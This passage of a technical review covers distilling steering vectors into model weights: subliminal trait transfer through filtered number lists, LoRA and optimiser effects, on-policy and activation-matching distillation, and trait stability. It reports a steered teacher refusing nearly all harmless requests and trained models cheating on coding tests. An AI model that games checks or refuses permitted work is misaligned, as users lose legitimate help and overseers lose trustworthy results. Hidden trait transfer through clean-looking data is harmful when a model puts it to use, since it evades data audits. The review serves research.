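*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* studies the same problem with a student whose only trainable part is the vector. It compares training on the teacher's sampled tokens with training on the teacher's full probabilities for the same text. Samples are noisier, so a student needs many of them, which helps explain why these experiments use tens of thousands of lists.

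### Steered and prompted teachers compared

Hadley and Gultepe compared students of steered teachers with students of teachers given a system prompt about an animal. They made a steering vector for each of 55 animals by asking the model to "Tell me about" the animal, recording the activations and subtracting the average over all the animals. They added the vector at layer 14 of Gemma 2B or layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B and collected 30,000 number lists from each teacher.

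Both methods reliably raised the student's preference for the target animal. Gemma responded slightly more to steered teachers. Llama responded far more to prompted teachers, whose students named the target almost every time. Steered teachers are not always stronger than prompted ones, despite the results of Morgulis and Hewitt.

In a student of a teacher steered towards cats, alignment with the cat vector peaked sharply at the layer where the teacher had been steered, and the output words that the student's shift promoted most were forms of "cat". A prompted student showed no such peak, and the words its shift promoted were mostly unrelated to cats.

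Hadley and Gultepe then froze the weights and trained only a vector on each set of number lists. Training the vector transferred the preference better than a full LoRA did on data from steered teachers, but didn't reliably transfer it on data from prompted teachers. They conclude that students of prompted teachers don't learn a steering vector.

Hadley and Gultepe's result conflicts with that of Blank and colleagues, who found that students of prompted teachers do learn a steering vector. The conflict may come partly from what each group measured. Hadley and Gultepe compared the prompted student with the vector from "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues compared it with the shift that the system prompt caused. A student could match that shift and still have little in common with the "Tell me about cats" vector.

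The failure to train a vector on prompted data is harder to dismiss, especially since Morgulis and Hewitt had the same difficulty. Perhaps a prompt changes the activations at many layers, so a vector at one fixed layer can't reproduce enough of its effect. In Qwen, though, Blank and colleagues added the student's vector at every layer when they tested whether it was sufficient. The groups also used different models for their main experiments. Blank and colleagues' conference abstract describes subliminal learning as "mediated by a single steering vector", while their current paper describes it as "primarily mediated" by one.

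All three groups agree on steered teachers, the case that matters for distilling a steered model. They found that the student's activations shift along the teacher's vector.

Hadley and Gultepe also looked for the vector before any training. They averaged the reference model's gradients over each steered dataset and compared the result with the vector. The two were clearly correlated in Gemma and more weakly in Llama, as expected from the gradient argument. The reference model's activations on the same data showed no such correlation. To use this method to catch hidden traits in someone else's data, an auditor would have to know which vectors to look for. A developer who distils a steered model already has the vector, and could use the gradient as a quick check on the filtered answers before training a student.

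### Whether transfer needs LoRA or Adam

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning is a side effect of how people usually fine-tune. The students were trained on 10,000 number lists from prompted teachers, using LoRAs of different ranks. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked in the middle and fell again at high ranks. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

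Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning failed with prompted teachers, in Qwen, Llama and OLMo. They added a second condition, that the optimiser must be adaptive. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights. The preference for cats transferred with Adam but not with SGD, even when the researchers adjusted the learning rates so that both reached a similar training loss.

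They traced the failure to a small share of LoRA weights whose very large gradients dominate the updates in SGD. To test this, they ran Adam for one pass, recorded its step size for each weight, and used these fixed sizes with SGD. The trait then transferred. It also transferred when they froze the tenth of the weights with the smallest step sizes (those with the largest gradients) and gave all the others the same step size.

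Later work has weakened both conditions. The best learning rate for a LoRA depends on its rank, so comparing ranks at one learning rate, as Nief and colleagues did, puts some ranks at a disadvantage. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore tunes the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning, and excludes rates that make the student's answers incoherent. Morgulis and Hewitt cite a follow-up study in which transfer occurred at every rank once the researchers tuned the learning rate and the amount of data.

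The amount of data seems to matter most at high ranks. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on 100,000 number lists. Training raised the log-probability of answers showing the trait by 3.87 nats at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, and all 12 students gained at each rank. The effect can therefore survive at a rank 32 times higher. These results don't directly contradict the decline that Nief and colleagues saw, because log-probability can detect a trait that is still too weak to appear in sampled answers.

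Plain SGD also works if the learning rate is high enough. Morgulis and Hewitt used a rate of 0.3 for Qwen, compared with 0.0002 for Adam. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which uses fine-tuned teachers, found that SGD with LoRA transferred a preference at least as strongly as Adam with weight decay (AdamW), at a learning rate several hundred times larger. Nief and colleagues also got SGD to work, though Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. The outlier gradients don't prevent transfer, but they probably make SGD hard to tune.

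The table collects the results for full fine-tuning and for SGD by the type of teacher.

| Study | Teacher | Full fine-tuning | LoRA with plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Prompted | No transfer | Transfer after tuning |
| Blank and colleagues | Prompted | No transfer | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | Steered | Transfer, weaker than with LoRA | Not reported |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered | Transfer | Transfer after tuning |
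| *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* | Fine-tuned | Transfer with SGD, none with AdamW | Transfer after tuning |

Every study that used full fine-tuning on a steered teacher's data found some transfer. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, alignment exceeded 0.3 for every trait, compared with 0.5 under LoRA, and the students' answers shifted less often. The failures to transfer all involve prompted or fine-tuned teachers, usually with about 10,000 lists. A developer distilling a steered model can therefore use either method, but LoRA with Adam is safer because it has worked in all three sets of experiments with steered teachers.

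Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depended heavily on the system prompt. In one experiment, they trained Qwen at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. The training used Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training. With an empty system prompt, it named them 12.9% of the time.

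They traced the effect to tokens that appeared in both training and testing. Switching the LoRA on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the preference, and switching it off only there removed most of it. This fits the view that a LoRA acts as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. The word "Qwen" appeared in every training example, so a LoRA could learn to add its vector there and almost nowhere else.

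Students of steered teachers might depend less on the system prompt, because steering usually acts on every kind of text. The alignment that Morgulis and Hewitt found on unrelated questions is encouraging, but neither they nor the other two groups reported testing students of steered teachers with a changed system prompt.

Results also vary with the random seed. Nief and colleagues found that the seed for generating the number lists mattered much more than the seed for training. Morgulis and Hewitt saw the same target transfer strongly with one seed and hardly at all with another. A developer whose first student doesn't show the trait should generate a new set of answers before giving up on the vector.

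### Training on ordinary text

No one appears to have published an experiment that uses the whole recipe on ordinary answers and includes trait, coherence and capability scores from before and after, so evidence for the full recipe is limited.

Blank and colleagues ran the two closest experiments to check whether their results held beyond number lists. In one, the teacher answered programming questions. In the other, a Llama 3.1 8B teacher paraphrased a public set of instructions and answers while keeping their meaning. Both experiments started with teachers prompted to love cats or tigers. The researchers then replaced the prompt with a steering vector, trained students on the steered model's output, and found that the vector was enough to transfer the preference.

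So steering can pass into a student through code and English prose as well as numbers. But the teacher was completing a fixed task with the trait hidden, and the filter removed any mention of the animal. Lu and colleagues use a steered teacher on ordinary reasoning text, but their student writes the text, so their experiments don't test training on a teacher's samples.

None of the three groups that studied steered number lists reports a coherence score or a general capability benchmark for its students. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* notes that too high a learning rate can make a student answer in repeated numbers or broken text. Some of that damage is probably specific to training on numbers, so a student trained on good prose should be less prone to it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* comes closer to measuring damage to the student by plotting transfer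 under full fine-tuning against the increase in the student's loss on the Pile, a large collection of general text.

Ordinary answers may transfer a trait differently from lists of random numbers. According to Morgulis and Hewitt's summary, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* attributes the transfer to "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would choose different continuations. A list of random numbers has many positions where several choices are about equally likely, so even a slight effect from steering can change which one the teacher picks. In an answer about red wine, grammar and the facts determine many of the words. Fewer tokens would therefore carry the trait, but each cheerful word would carry far more of it than a number does.

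When the trait is visible in the training answers, the student also has an easier way to lower its loss: it can copy stock phrases, which number lists don't contain. A student trained on cheerful answers could learn to open with "Happy to help!" and close with a joke, without shifting its activations along the vector on every kind of question. It might then score high on the trait for questions like those in training but have a lower alignment than students trained on number lists. To check, a developer would have to measure alignment on ordinary answers and test the student on questions where the stock phrases don't fit.

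## Other ways to write a steering effect into the weights

A developer can train the student on the steered teacher's probabilities or activations instead of its sampled answers. If the steering is a constant vector, the developer can edit the weights without training on any text. The developer can also replace the steered teacher with a prompted model.

| Method | What it matches | What it needs | Main risk |
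|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on filtered samples | Accepted answers | Teacher samples and a judge | Errors that the judge misses |
| Probability matching | Next-token probabilities | The steered teacher running during training | No filter on the teacher's probabilities |
| Activation matching | Internal state at chosen layers | Access to activations, and text from any source | Small mismatches that damage the output |
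| Direct edit | The vector, or a difference between two sets of weights | A suitable bias, or two fine-tuned copies | All of steering's side effects |
| Prompt distillation | A prompted model's answers | An instruction that works | A weak or uneven trait |

### Probabilities instead of samples

A sampled answer has only one token at each position, but the teacher gave a probability to every token in the vocabulary. In the earlier example, the teacher gave a cheerful word a probability of 0.28 and the student gave it 0.05. The push from each sample then has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so it takes about 380 samples at that position to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the mean. Using the teacher's probabilities gives a push of exactly 0.23 from a single pass.

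One method is to run the steered teacher on the filtered answers again and train the student to match the teacher's whole distribution at each token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, storing these distributions for a million tokens would take about 300 gigabytes, so it is easier to recompute them during training.

Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities loses part of the benefit of filtering. In the filtering example, the filter cut the share of sentences that began with "Hooray" from 20% to 8%. SFT on the accepted answers teaches the student the 8% rate, but matching the teacher's probabilities on the same answers teaches it the 20% rate, because those probabilities don't depend on whether the rest of the answer will pass the filter.

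In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only supplies probabilities. If the student has just written two plain sentences about cold water and salt, the teacher's probabilities show how a cheerful model would continue from there. SFT trains the student on a position like that only if the teacher happened to write something similar. However, on-policy distillation requires the student to generate new text throughout training, with the steering code running alongside. Memory use needn't double, because with LoRA the teacher can be the same frozen model with the LoRA off and the vector on.

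### Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation

Lu and colleagues used on-policy training to improve reasoning models at maths. To build the vector for their main model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, they sampled four attempts at each of 512 problems. Attempts that reached the right answer within 8,192 tokens formed one group. The other group held everything else, including correct attempts that took longer. They scaled every token's activation to length one, averaged within each group, subtracted, and scaled the result d to length one. The teacher is a frozen copy of the reference model with

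h′ = h + α‖h‖d

so α = 0.3 moves each activation by 30% of its own length.

To choose the layer and α, they took attempts from the second group on 256 other problems, cut them off partway, and had the model finish each one with and without the vector. At layer 18 with α = 0.3, the vector raised the share of correct endings from 26.6% to 66.0%.

The student then wrote one answer per training problem, and training lowered the loss

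L = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ Σᵥ min( p_T(v) ln( p_T(v) / p_S(v) ), τ ) ]

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v at position t. Without the cap τ, the inner sum would be the KL divergence from teacher to student. Lu and colleagues set τ to 0.06 so that no single token dominates. Training used 200 updates on batches of 32 problems, and only the first 4,096 tokens of each answer.

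The cap could be a problem when distilling a cheerful assistant. As the loss is written, a term above the cap no longer contributes to the gradient. The cheerful word in the example has a term of 0.28 × ln(0.28/0.05) = 0.48, far above the cap of 0.06, so its term no longer raises its logit. The remaining terms favour the other words, which pushes the cheerful word's logit down by about 0.04 when it should rise by 0.23. This may do little harm in maths, where the useful changes are perhaps small and spread over many tokens. A developer distilling a personality should probably raise or remove the cap.

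The table gives mean accuracy, in percent, over four sets of competition maths problems.

| Model | Reference model | SFT on reference solutions | Student | Steered teacher writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 40.3 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1 | 59.6 | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 59.9 | 68.0 | 62.1 |
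| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 62.4 |

The student improved on the reference model in all five cases. The models in the SFT column trained on reference solutions that came with the dataset, so that column is not a fair test of the plain method. Lu and colleagues didn't run SFT on text from the steered teacher, so their results don't show whether on-policy training beats SFT when both use the same teacher.

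The most surprising result is in the last column, where the teacher that raised the main model to 71.9% scores only 25.6% when it writes its own solutions. Sampling from it would have produced mostly wrong answers, yet its token-by-token predictions on the student's text were useful, probably because the teacher's mistakes can't compound when the student writes every token. On-policy training may therefore work with a teacher steered too strongly for sampling.

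This result also suggests that the student should not become too much like its teacher. Without the cap, a student identical to the teacher would have the lowest loss but would score 25.6%. The gain must therefore depend on stopping well before the student matches the teacher, on the cap, or on both. Training with a weaker teacher (α = 0.05 at the same layer) did not solve this problem. It was one of five alternative settings, all of which finished between 68.7% and 69.9%.

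The direction of the vector matters. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with a random vector, a shuffled copy or its reverse, accuracy fell as training went on. The size of the gain is less certain, because the 71.9% appears to be the best of several checkpoints, and vectors built from smaller sets of problems produced students that scored between 70.4% and 72.1%. This variation is smaller than the lead over the reference model, but not smaller than the lead over GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scored 70.8%.

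### SafeSteer and the choice of tokens

An on-policy loss can also cover only part of the vocabulary. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used such a loss to make four small chat models refuse more harmful requests without losing other abilities. They built a refusal vector from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and added it at every token. The resulting teacher refuses almost everything. It declined 96% to 100% of 805 harmless requests, including one about cleaning a showerhead.

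Next they looked for the tokens that express refusal. The teacher wrote refusals to harmless instructions, and at each of the first five or seven tokens they ranked the vocabulary by ln(p_T(v)/p₀(v)), which is how much steering had raised each token's log-probability. A token got one vote for each position where it ranked in the top 200, and the 50 tokens with the most votes formed the set S. S contained openings such as "Sorry" when they used only the first token of each refusal, and also reasons such as "illegal" and "harmful" when they used the first seven.

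The text used to rank tokens can matter a great deal. Ranking them on text from the unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct filled the set with paragraph breaks, and training on that set raised the model's compliance with one benchmark's harmful requests from 1% to 75%.

In the final step, the student wrote eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. Training lowered

Σ p_S(v) ln( p_S(v) / p_T(v) ), summed over v in S

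This has the form of the reverse KL divergence, which is weighted by the student's probabilities. Reverse KL favours a student that concentrates on one of the teacher's likely responses, whereas forward KL favours one that covers them all. Li and colleagues preferred reverse KL because refusals are much alike. In their tests, forward KL harmed maths performance more than reverse KL did in all four models.

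When the sum leaves out most of the vocabulary, matching the teacher no longer gives the lowest loss. The derivative of p_S ln(p_S/p_T) with respect to p_S is ln(p_S/p_T) + 1, which is zero at p_S = p_T/e. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the student gives it 0.29. Training therefore pushes the student toward a milder version of the teacher. Rescaling the probabilities within S to add up to one removes this effect. When Li and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became safer but scored three points lower on general ability.

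| Model | Harmful requests that succeed: before → after | General ability: before → after | Harmless requests refused: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.87% → 0.91% | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.59% → 1.48% | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.26% → 4.06% | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.75% → 3.54% | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6% → 1.2% |

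The safety gains are large in the Qwen models and small in the Llama models, which were trained at a tenth of the learning rate. Refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled in both Qwen models. Li and colleagues conclude that the students don't over-refuse, which is fair compared with a teacher that refuses everything. The table shows ability scores at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its accuracy on one maths test fell from 35.4% to 23.8%.

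Li and colleagues' student models learned to refuse mainly harmful requests, even though their teacher was steered towards refusal on every prompt. Every training prompt was harmful, training lasted only about 25 updates, and the reference models could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so a small push towards refusal was enough to change the response to harmful requests and few others. A developer who wants a model to be cheerful on every topic needs varied prompts and longer training. A list of 50 tokens also suits refusals better than a personality, which can show in almost any choice of words.

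### Matching activations

The student can also learn from the teacher's internal state. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, introduced an early method of this kind, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA). It starts from ordinary questions and answers that need not show the trait. The frozen reference model reads each pair three times: once as it stands, once with an instruction that calls for the trait, and once with an instruction for the opposite. The difference between the last two sets of activations is a contrast vector c(x), which changes with the text. A copy of the model with a LoRA on its attention weights reads the plain version, and training shrinks the distance

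‖ h_student(x) − ( h_reference(x) + αc(x) + βv ) ‖

at chosen layers, over the tokens of the answer. The term βv is optional and adds a fixed steering vector. With α at zero, LoRRA distils ordinary steering. With β at zero, it distils the contrast between two prompts, which *Representation Engineering* reports to be a much stronger way to control a model than a fixed vector.

This method needs no samples from the teacher, no judge and no text that shows the trait. It constrains the student's shift more tightly than text can, because the distance counts every direction equally, including those that don't affect the next token. This equal weighting is also a weakness, because a student can have a small loss and still be wrong in the few directions that matter most.

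Activation matching doesn't let the developer filter out garbled answers either. If a student matched the steered model exactly at the target layer, and the later layers were unchanged, it would behave identically, garbled answers included. There is even less reason to train this way for a constant vector, because a bias gives exactly the same result. LoRRA makes more sense when the target varies with the text, as c(x) does.

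Christopher Ackerman's 2024 paper on *representation tuning* applied a similar idea to honesty in Llama-2-13b-chat. The first term of his loss depends on the cosine similarity between the activations and an honesty vector in layers 11 to 17, at one position just before the answer. It sets the direction of the shift but not its size. The second term, which has a lower weight, is the usual token loss and keeps the output from degenerating.

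Ackerman trained the model on true-or-false questions, then tested it on 41 open-ended prompts designed to elicit lies. Two judge models compared the answers in pairs. On the 21 prompts where a lie would have been useful, GPT-4 rated the tuned model more honest than the original in 76% of cases and less honest in 10%. A model trained on the same questions with the token loss alone showed no significant change. The tuned model also did slightly better than run-time steering, but with so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance.

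The token-only model is a weak stand-in for SFT on steered answers because it was trained on a single letter per question, A or B, and saw no honest answers in prose. The experiment therefore shows that activation matching can generalise when training on one-letter labels doesn't, but not that it beats training on thousands of full answers. Ackerman also found it easy to tune the models too much and get gibberish, and the tuned models seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

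### Editing the weights directly

Adding αv to a layer's bias reproduces the steered model exactly, with no training or data, so it is the obvious choice for a developer who is satisfied with the steered model. It also reproduces every garbled answer, because there are no samples to filter. At the high steering strength in the worked example, the edited model would give 300 incoherent answers in 1,000. A student trained only on the 700 coherent ones should give fewer.

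A bias also adds the same vector at every token of every request. It can't be turned off for the prompt, for the first 256 tokens, or for tokens that already show the trait. If the model has no bias in the right place, adding one makes the model non-standard and harder to serve.

If a layer has no bias, the developer can approximate one, as a LoRA can, by adding αvμᵀ/‖μ‖² to the layer's weight matrix, where μ is the average input to the layer. If the inputs' components along μ vary by 30% either way, the steering strength ranges from 0.7α to 1.3α. If the inputs have little in common, the strength varies widely and can change sign. SFT has an advantage here because gradient descent can adjust the edit wherever it makes the text worse.

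Putting the change into the weights doesn't remove the trade-off between trait and coherence. Xu and colleagues scaled up and down both LoRAs and updates to a single weight matrix, and found the same pattern as with steering vectors. A developer who doubles the scale of a merged LoRA to get a more cheerful model should expect the same kind of damage to coherence as from doubling α.

Weight arithmetic uses differences between whole sets of weights. In its basic form, which Kunda and colleagues call task arithmetic, the developer subtracts the reference model's weights from a fine-tuned model's and adds a multiple of the difference to the reference model. A negative multiple suppresses the fine-tuned behaviour.

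For a personality, it helps to fine-tune two copies in opposite directions. Suppose one copy trains on cheerful answers and the other on gloomy answers to the same questions. If t is the change due to the trait and c is the change due to everything the two datasets share, then to first order

W₊ = W₀ + t + c and W₋ = W₀ − t + c, so (W₊ − W₋)/2 = t

Adding t to W₀ gives the trait without c. The subtraction that isolates t is the same one that builds a steering vector, applied to weights instead of activations. This method suits steered teachers well because the developer can generate the two datasets with strengths α and −α. The shared part c then includes whatever a model learns from retraining on its own samples, along with any damage that steering does equally in both directions. Some damage would remain in t, since Izawa and colleagues found that amplifying a trait harms coherence more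 than suppressing it does.

This method requires two rounds of sampling and training. The algebra also assumes small changes, and reversing the steering vector doesn't always produce the opposite trait. For example, steering away from cheerfulness might give terse answers instead of gloomy ones, in which case the weight difference would also make the model wordier.

Weight differences are easier to combine than vectors. Kunda and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuned behaviours added together accurately, while steering for several behaviours at once remains difficult. They improve on plain addition by training a small correction for each combination of behaviours. A developer who wants a cheerful, concise assistant could distil one student for each trait and add their weight changes, but should test the combination as carefully as a new model.

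### Prompted teachers

Prompt distillation replaces the vector with an instruction such as "be cheerful" and keeps the other steps, including the filter. Context distillation, which the steering method is based on, also uses an instruction. The developer doesn't have to find a vector or choose a layer and strength, and can generate the answers with ordinary serving software. It helps to also check the answers for mentions of the instruction, because a prompted teacher sometimes refers to it, and the student may learn to mention an instruction that isn't there.

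A prompt is the better teacher when the behaviour depends on facts or on position in the text. Bas and Novak's results on public figures showed this for facts. Heyman and Vandeputte tested dependence on position with formatting instructions, such as writing without commas. They trained a constant vector for each instruction and added it at one layer in each of four models. With the vector, the models followed the instructions in 11% to 19% of cases, compared with 7% to 12% without steering and 62% to 86% with a prompt.

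Their measurements suggest that this is because a constant vector shifts the activations equally at every token, whereas a prompt changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They found this by comparing a model's activations with and without the prompt. Adding a separate vector at every layer closed much of the gap, with between 37% and 69% of instructions followed.

For personalities, the answer depends on how the developer makes the vector. The table shows the average trait score for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with the steering strength set so that the steered model's answers were as coherent as the prompted model's.

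| Model | Prompt | Mean-difference vector, one layer | Trained vectors, every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 91.5 | 28.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.7 | 30.2 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.6 |

The usual mean-difference vector does much worse than the prompt in every model. Steering harder and filtering could close some of that gap, though a prompted teacher would need less filtering. The trained vectors do about as well as the prompt, but Heyman and Vandeputte trained them to imitate the prompted model's activations, so a developer must already have a prompt that works. For a trait as easy to ask for as cheerfulness, it makes sense to try prompting first.

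A vector is more useful when no instruction produces the behaviour. Telling a model to solve the problem correctly within 8,192 tokens is unlikely to help much, but Lu and colleagues built a vector from attempts that did. Safety training can also stop a prompt from working. Morgulis and Hewitt's steered teachers passed on target sentences that their prompted teachers could not, and Zeng and colleagues got evil answers from gpt-oss-20b only with a vector taken from another version of the model.

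Li and colleagues claim a similar advantage for refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a system prompt about safety lowered the success rate of harmful requests only from 4.59% to 4.46%, while the vector lowered it to zero. This comparison favours the vector, because the steered teacher refuses even harmless requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, and so would be expected to refuse harmful ones too. They also tried only one short prompt, and a more detailed one might have done better.

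Vectors have a clearer advantage over prompts in long answers, though the difference hardly matters for a short answer about red wine. Lu and colleagues compared their steered teacher with one given a reference solution before the student's text. On the same student answers, the changes indicated by the teacher with the solution were 97% as large as the steered teacher's over the first 2,000 tokens, but only 66% as large beyond 16,000. A prompt stays at the start of the text, where its influence can fade, whereas the code adds the vector at every token.

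A developer can also use both a prompt and a steering vector on the teacher, then train the student on the teacher's answers without either one. In Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting tests, the single-layer vectors achieved little alone but raised the prompted models' success by 6 to 16 percentage points. Coherence fell by half a point to four points, but a filter could remove some of the worst answers before the student trains on them.

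## How stable distilled traits are

A student model that is cheerful at the end of training may not stay that way. It could lose the trait when the topic changes, when a user tells it to stop being cheerful, or when another company fine-tunes it on support tickets. It could also stay cheerful but also flatter people. These problems need separate tests because a student can pass one and fail another.

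| Question | Test | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trait appear on prompts unlike the training set? | Trait score on new topics, formats and system prompts | Students of steered teachers, mostly trained on number lists |
| Does it last through contrary instructions and long conversations? | Trait score after an instruction to stop, and turn by turn | Characters distilled from prompted teachers |
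| Does it survive further fine-tuning? | Trait score before and after training on other data | Steering edited directly into the weights |
| Does it bring other traits with it? | Scores for traits that the developer didn't choose | Steered models, without distillation |

Only the first row includes experiments on distilled steering. The other rows rely on similar methods, whose results may not carry over.

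### Prompts unlike the training set

To test this, a developer needs one set of questions that resembles the training prompts and another that differs from them. If the student scores 40 points above the reference model on the familiar set and 10 points above it on the unfamiliar set, a quarter of the gain has carried over. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) computes a slope between the two kinds of score for both fine-tuned and steered models, but its steering results cover only one, unsafe persona.

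Students of steered teachers have passed a hard version of this test, since they trained on number lists and then showed the stronger traits on ordinary questions. Blank and colleagues also give examples from students of prompted teachers. One student, trained only on number lists from a teacher prompted to play a pirate, introduced itself as Captain Jack Blackbeard when asked how it would introduce itself at a party. Another, whose teacher was prompted to love haiku, answered "Tell me about a river" with three short lines of verse. Blank and colleagues selected these examples, and open-ended questions leave more room for a persona to show than practical questions do.

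A student that trains on ordinary answers might learn something narrower than the trait, such as a few stock phrases. The closest evidence comes from models fine-tuned on answers written in character, without steering. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on one subject area and tested them on others, including health, careers and car maintenance. Sycophancy and hallucination carried over strongly, and evil more weakly.

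Whether a trained trait holds can depend more on the format of the answer than on the subject of the question. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) taught models to avoid risky bets with money. In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to bets with computing time and more weakly to bets with lives or with another person's money. For comparison, the study included models trained directly on benchmark questions. When the test no longer listed the options, those models often answered in their training template and staked the whole budget on the gamble.

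A trait learned in conversation may also be missing when the model works as an agent. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The trained models gamed fewer single-turn writing tasks, such as a thank-you note that a grader scores by counting words like "grateful". But on coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, they cheated about as often as the original model.

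A developer should therefore test the cheerful student on code comments, one-word replies, long reports and tool use, as well as on new topics. They should also vary the system prompt, which mattered a lot in Nief and colleagues' experiments.

### Contrary instructions

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment on contrary instructions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, had a description of the character in its system prompt. Each student was first trained to favor the teacher's answers over its own plain ones. In a second stage, it wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, and was then trained on those texts. None of the training data was generated with steering.

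For the test, Maiya and colleagues asked 500 questions and added one of eight instructions to drop the character, such as an instruction to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to the model's real identity. A classifier then predicted which of the eleven characters each answer came from.

Prompted characters were the least stable and often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steered characters were much more stable in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Trained characters scored highest on average across the three models, and the second training stage improved them further.

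The classifier identifies the character but doesn't measure the quality of the answer, so it may favour exaggerated text. Steered answers were sometimes exaggerated to the point of incoherence. When a judge compared pairs of answers for coherence, it preferred the trained model to the steered one in 78% of cases for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. However, the steered answers were unfiltered. A student trained on filtered steered answers could be as coherent as the trained characters, but this experiment didn't test that.

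There is some reason to expect a student of a steered teacher to resist contrary instructions, because a vector shifts the teacher's activations whatever the instructions are. The vectors of Herbster and colleagues overcame much of the effect of a hostile system prompt. But the student has to learn this resistance from its training answers. If no training prompt asks for a flat tone, none of the answers will show the model staying cheerful despite such a request. The developer could add such prompts in step 3 of the procedure and keep the answers that stay cheerful.

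Developers don't always want a trait to persist. For example, a user who has just lost a parent and asks for plain answers should get them. The test should therefore have separate scores for the list of instructions the student should follow and the list it should resist.

### Long conversations

A long conversation can wear a trait down without any instruction to stop. *SPASM* (2026) measures this by asking the same probe question at intervals and turning each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning:

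drift at turn t = cosine distance between the answer at turn t and the answer at the start

Averaging the distance at each turn across conversations gives a curve, and the area under it measures total drift. The distance alone can't show whether the student has become gloomier or only changed its phrasing, so a developer should also record the trait score at each turn.

Prompted personas are known to fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One explanation is that the system prompt gets a shrinking share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. A distilled student doesn't rely on such a prompt, so its traits should fade less.

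Training a persona into the weights doesn't fully prevent drift, because the ordinary assistant persona also comes from training and it drifts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the activations of three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The models stayed close to their usual persona when the subject was coding or writing, but all three moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or turned to philosophy and the model's own nature.

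*ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in coding as well, but in far longer sessions, including one of 9,643 steps. Of the 23 models it tested, from ten organisations, some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Summarising the earlier context to save space, which coding tools do routinely, didn't reliably reset the persona. The two studies needn't conflict, since 15 turns may be too few for drift to appear in coding, and one study measured activations while the other measured answers.

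Some characters may also be more stable than others. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work with GPT-3.5 agents in which some personality profiles stayed more consistent than others.

None of these studies used a distilled trait. If the student has learned a roughly constant shift along the cheerful vector, a sad conversation should lower its activations along that vector about as much as it lowers the reference model's. The student would then become less cheerful but remain more cheerful than the reference model. To check this, the developer has to run the same conversations through both models.

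Maiya and colleagues tested a short version of the problem, in which the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The plain style of the first answer could lead the trained model to return to that style. They measured how well each character persisted using the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when every identification is correct.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
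|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation, then self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The plain method resembles the first row more closely, because its training answers are usually single turns. The second stage added 10,000 self-descriptions and 2,000 ten-turn conversations, so the gain could come from the longer conversations, the self-descriptions or the additional training itself. Sampling whole conversations from the steered teacher, and filtering them more strictly for repetition, would be a sensible precaution.

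### Further fine-tuning

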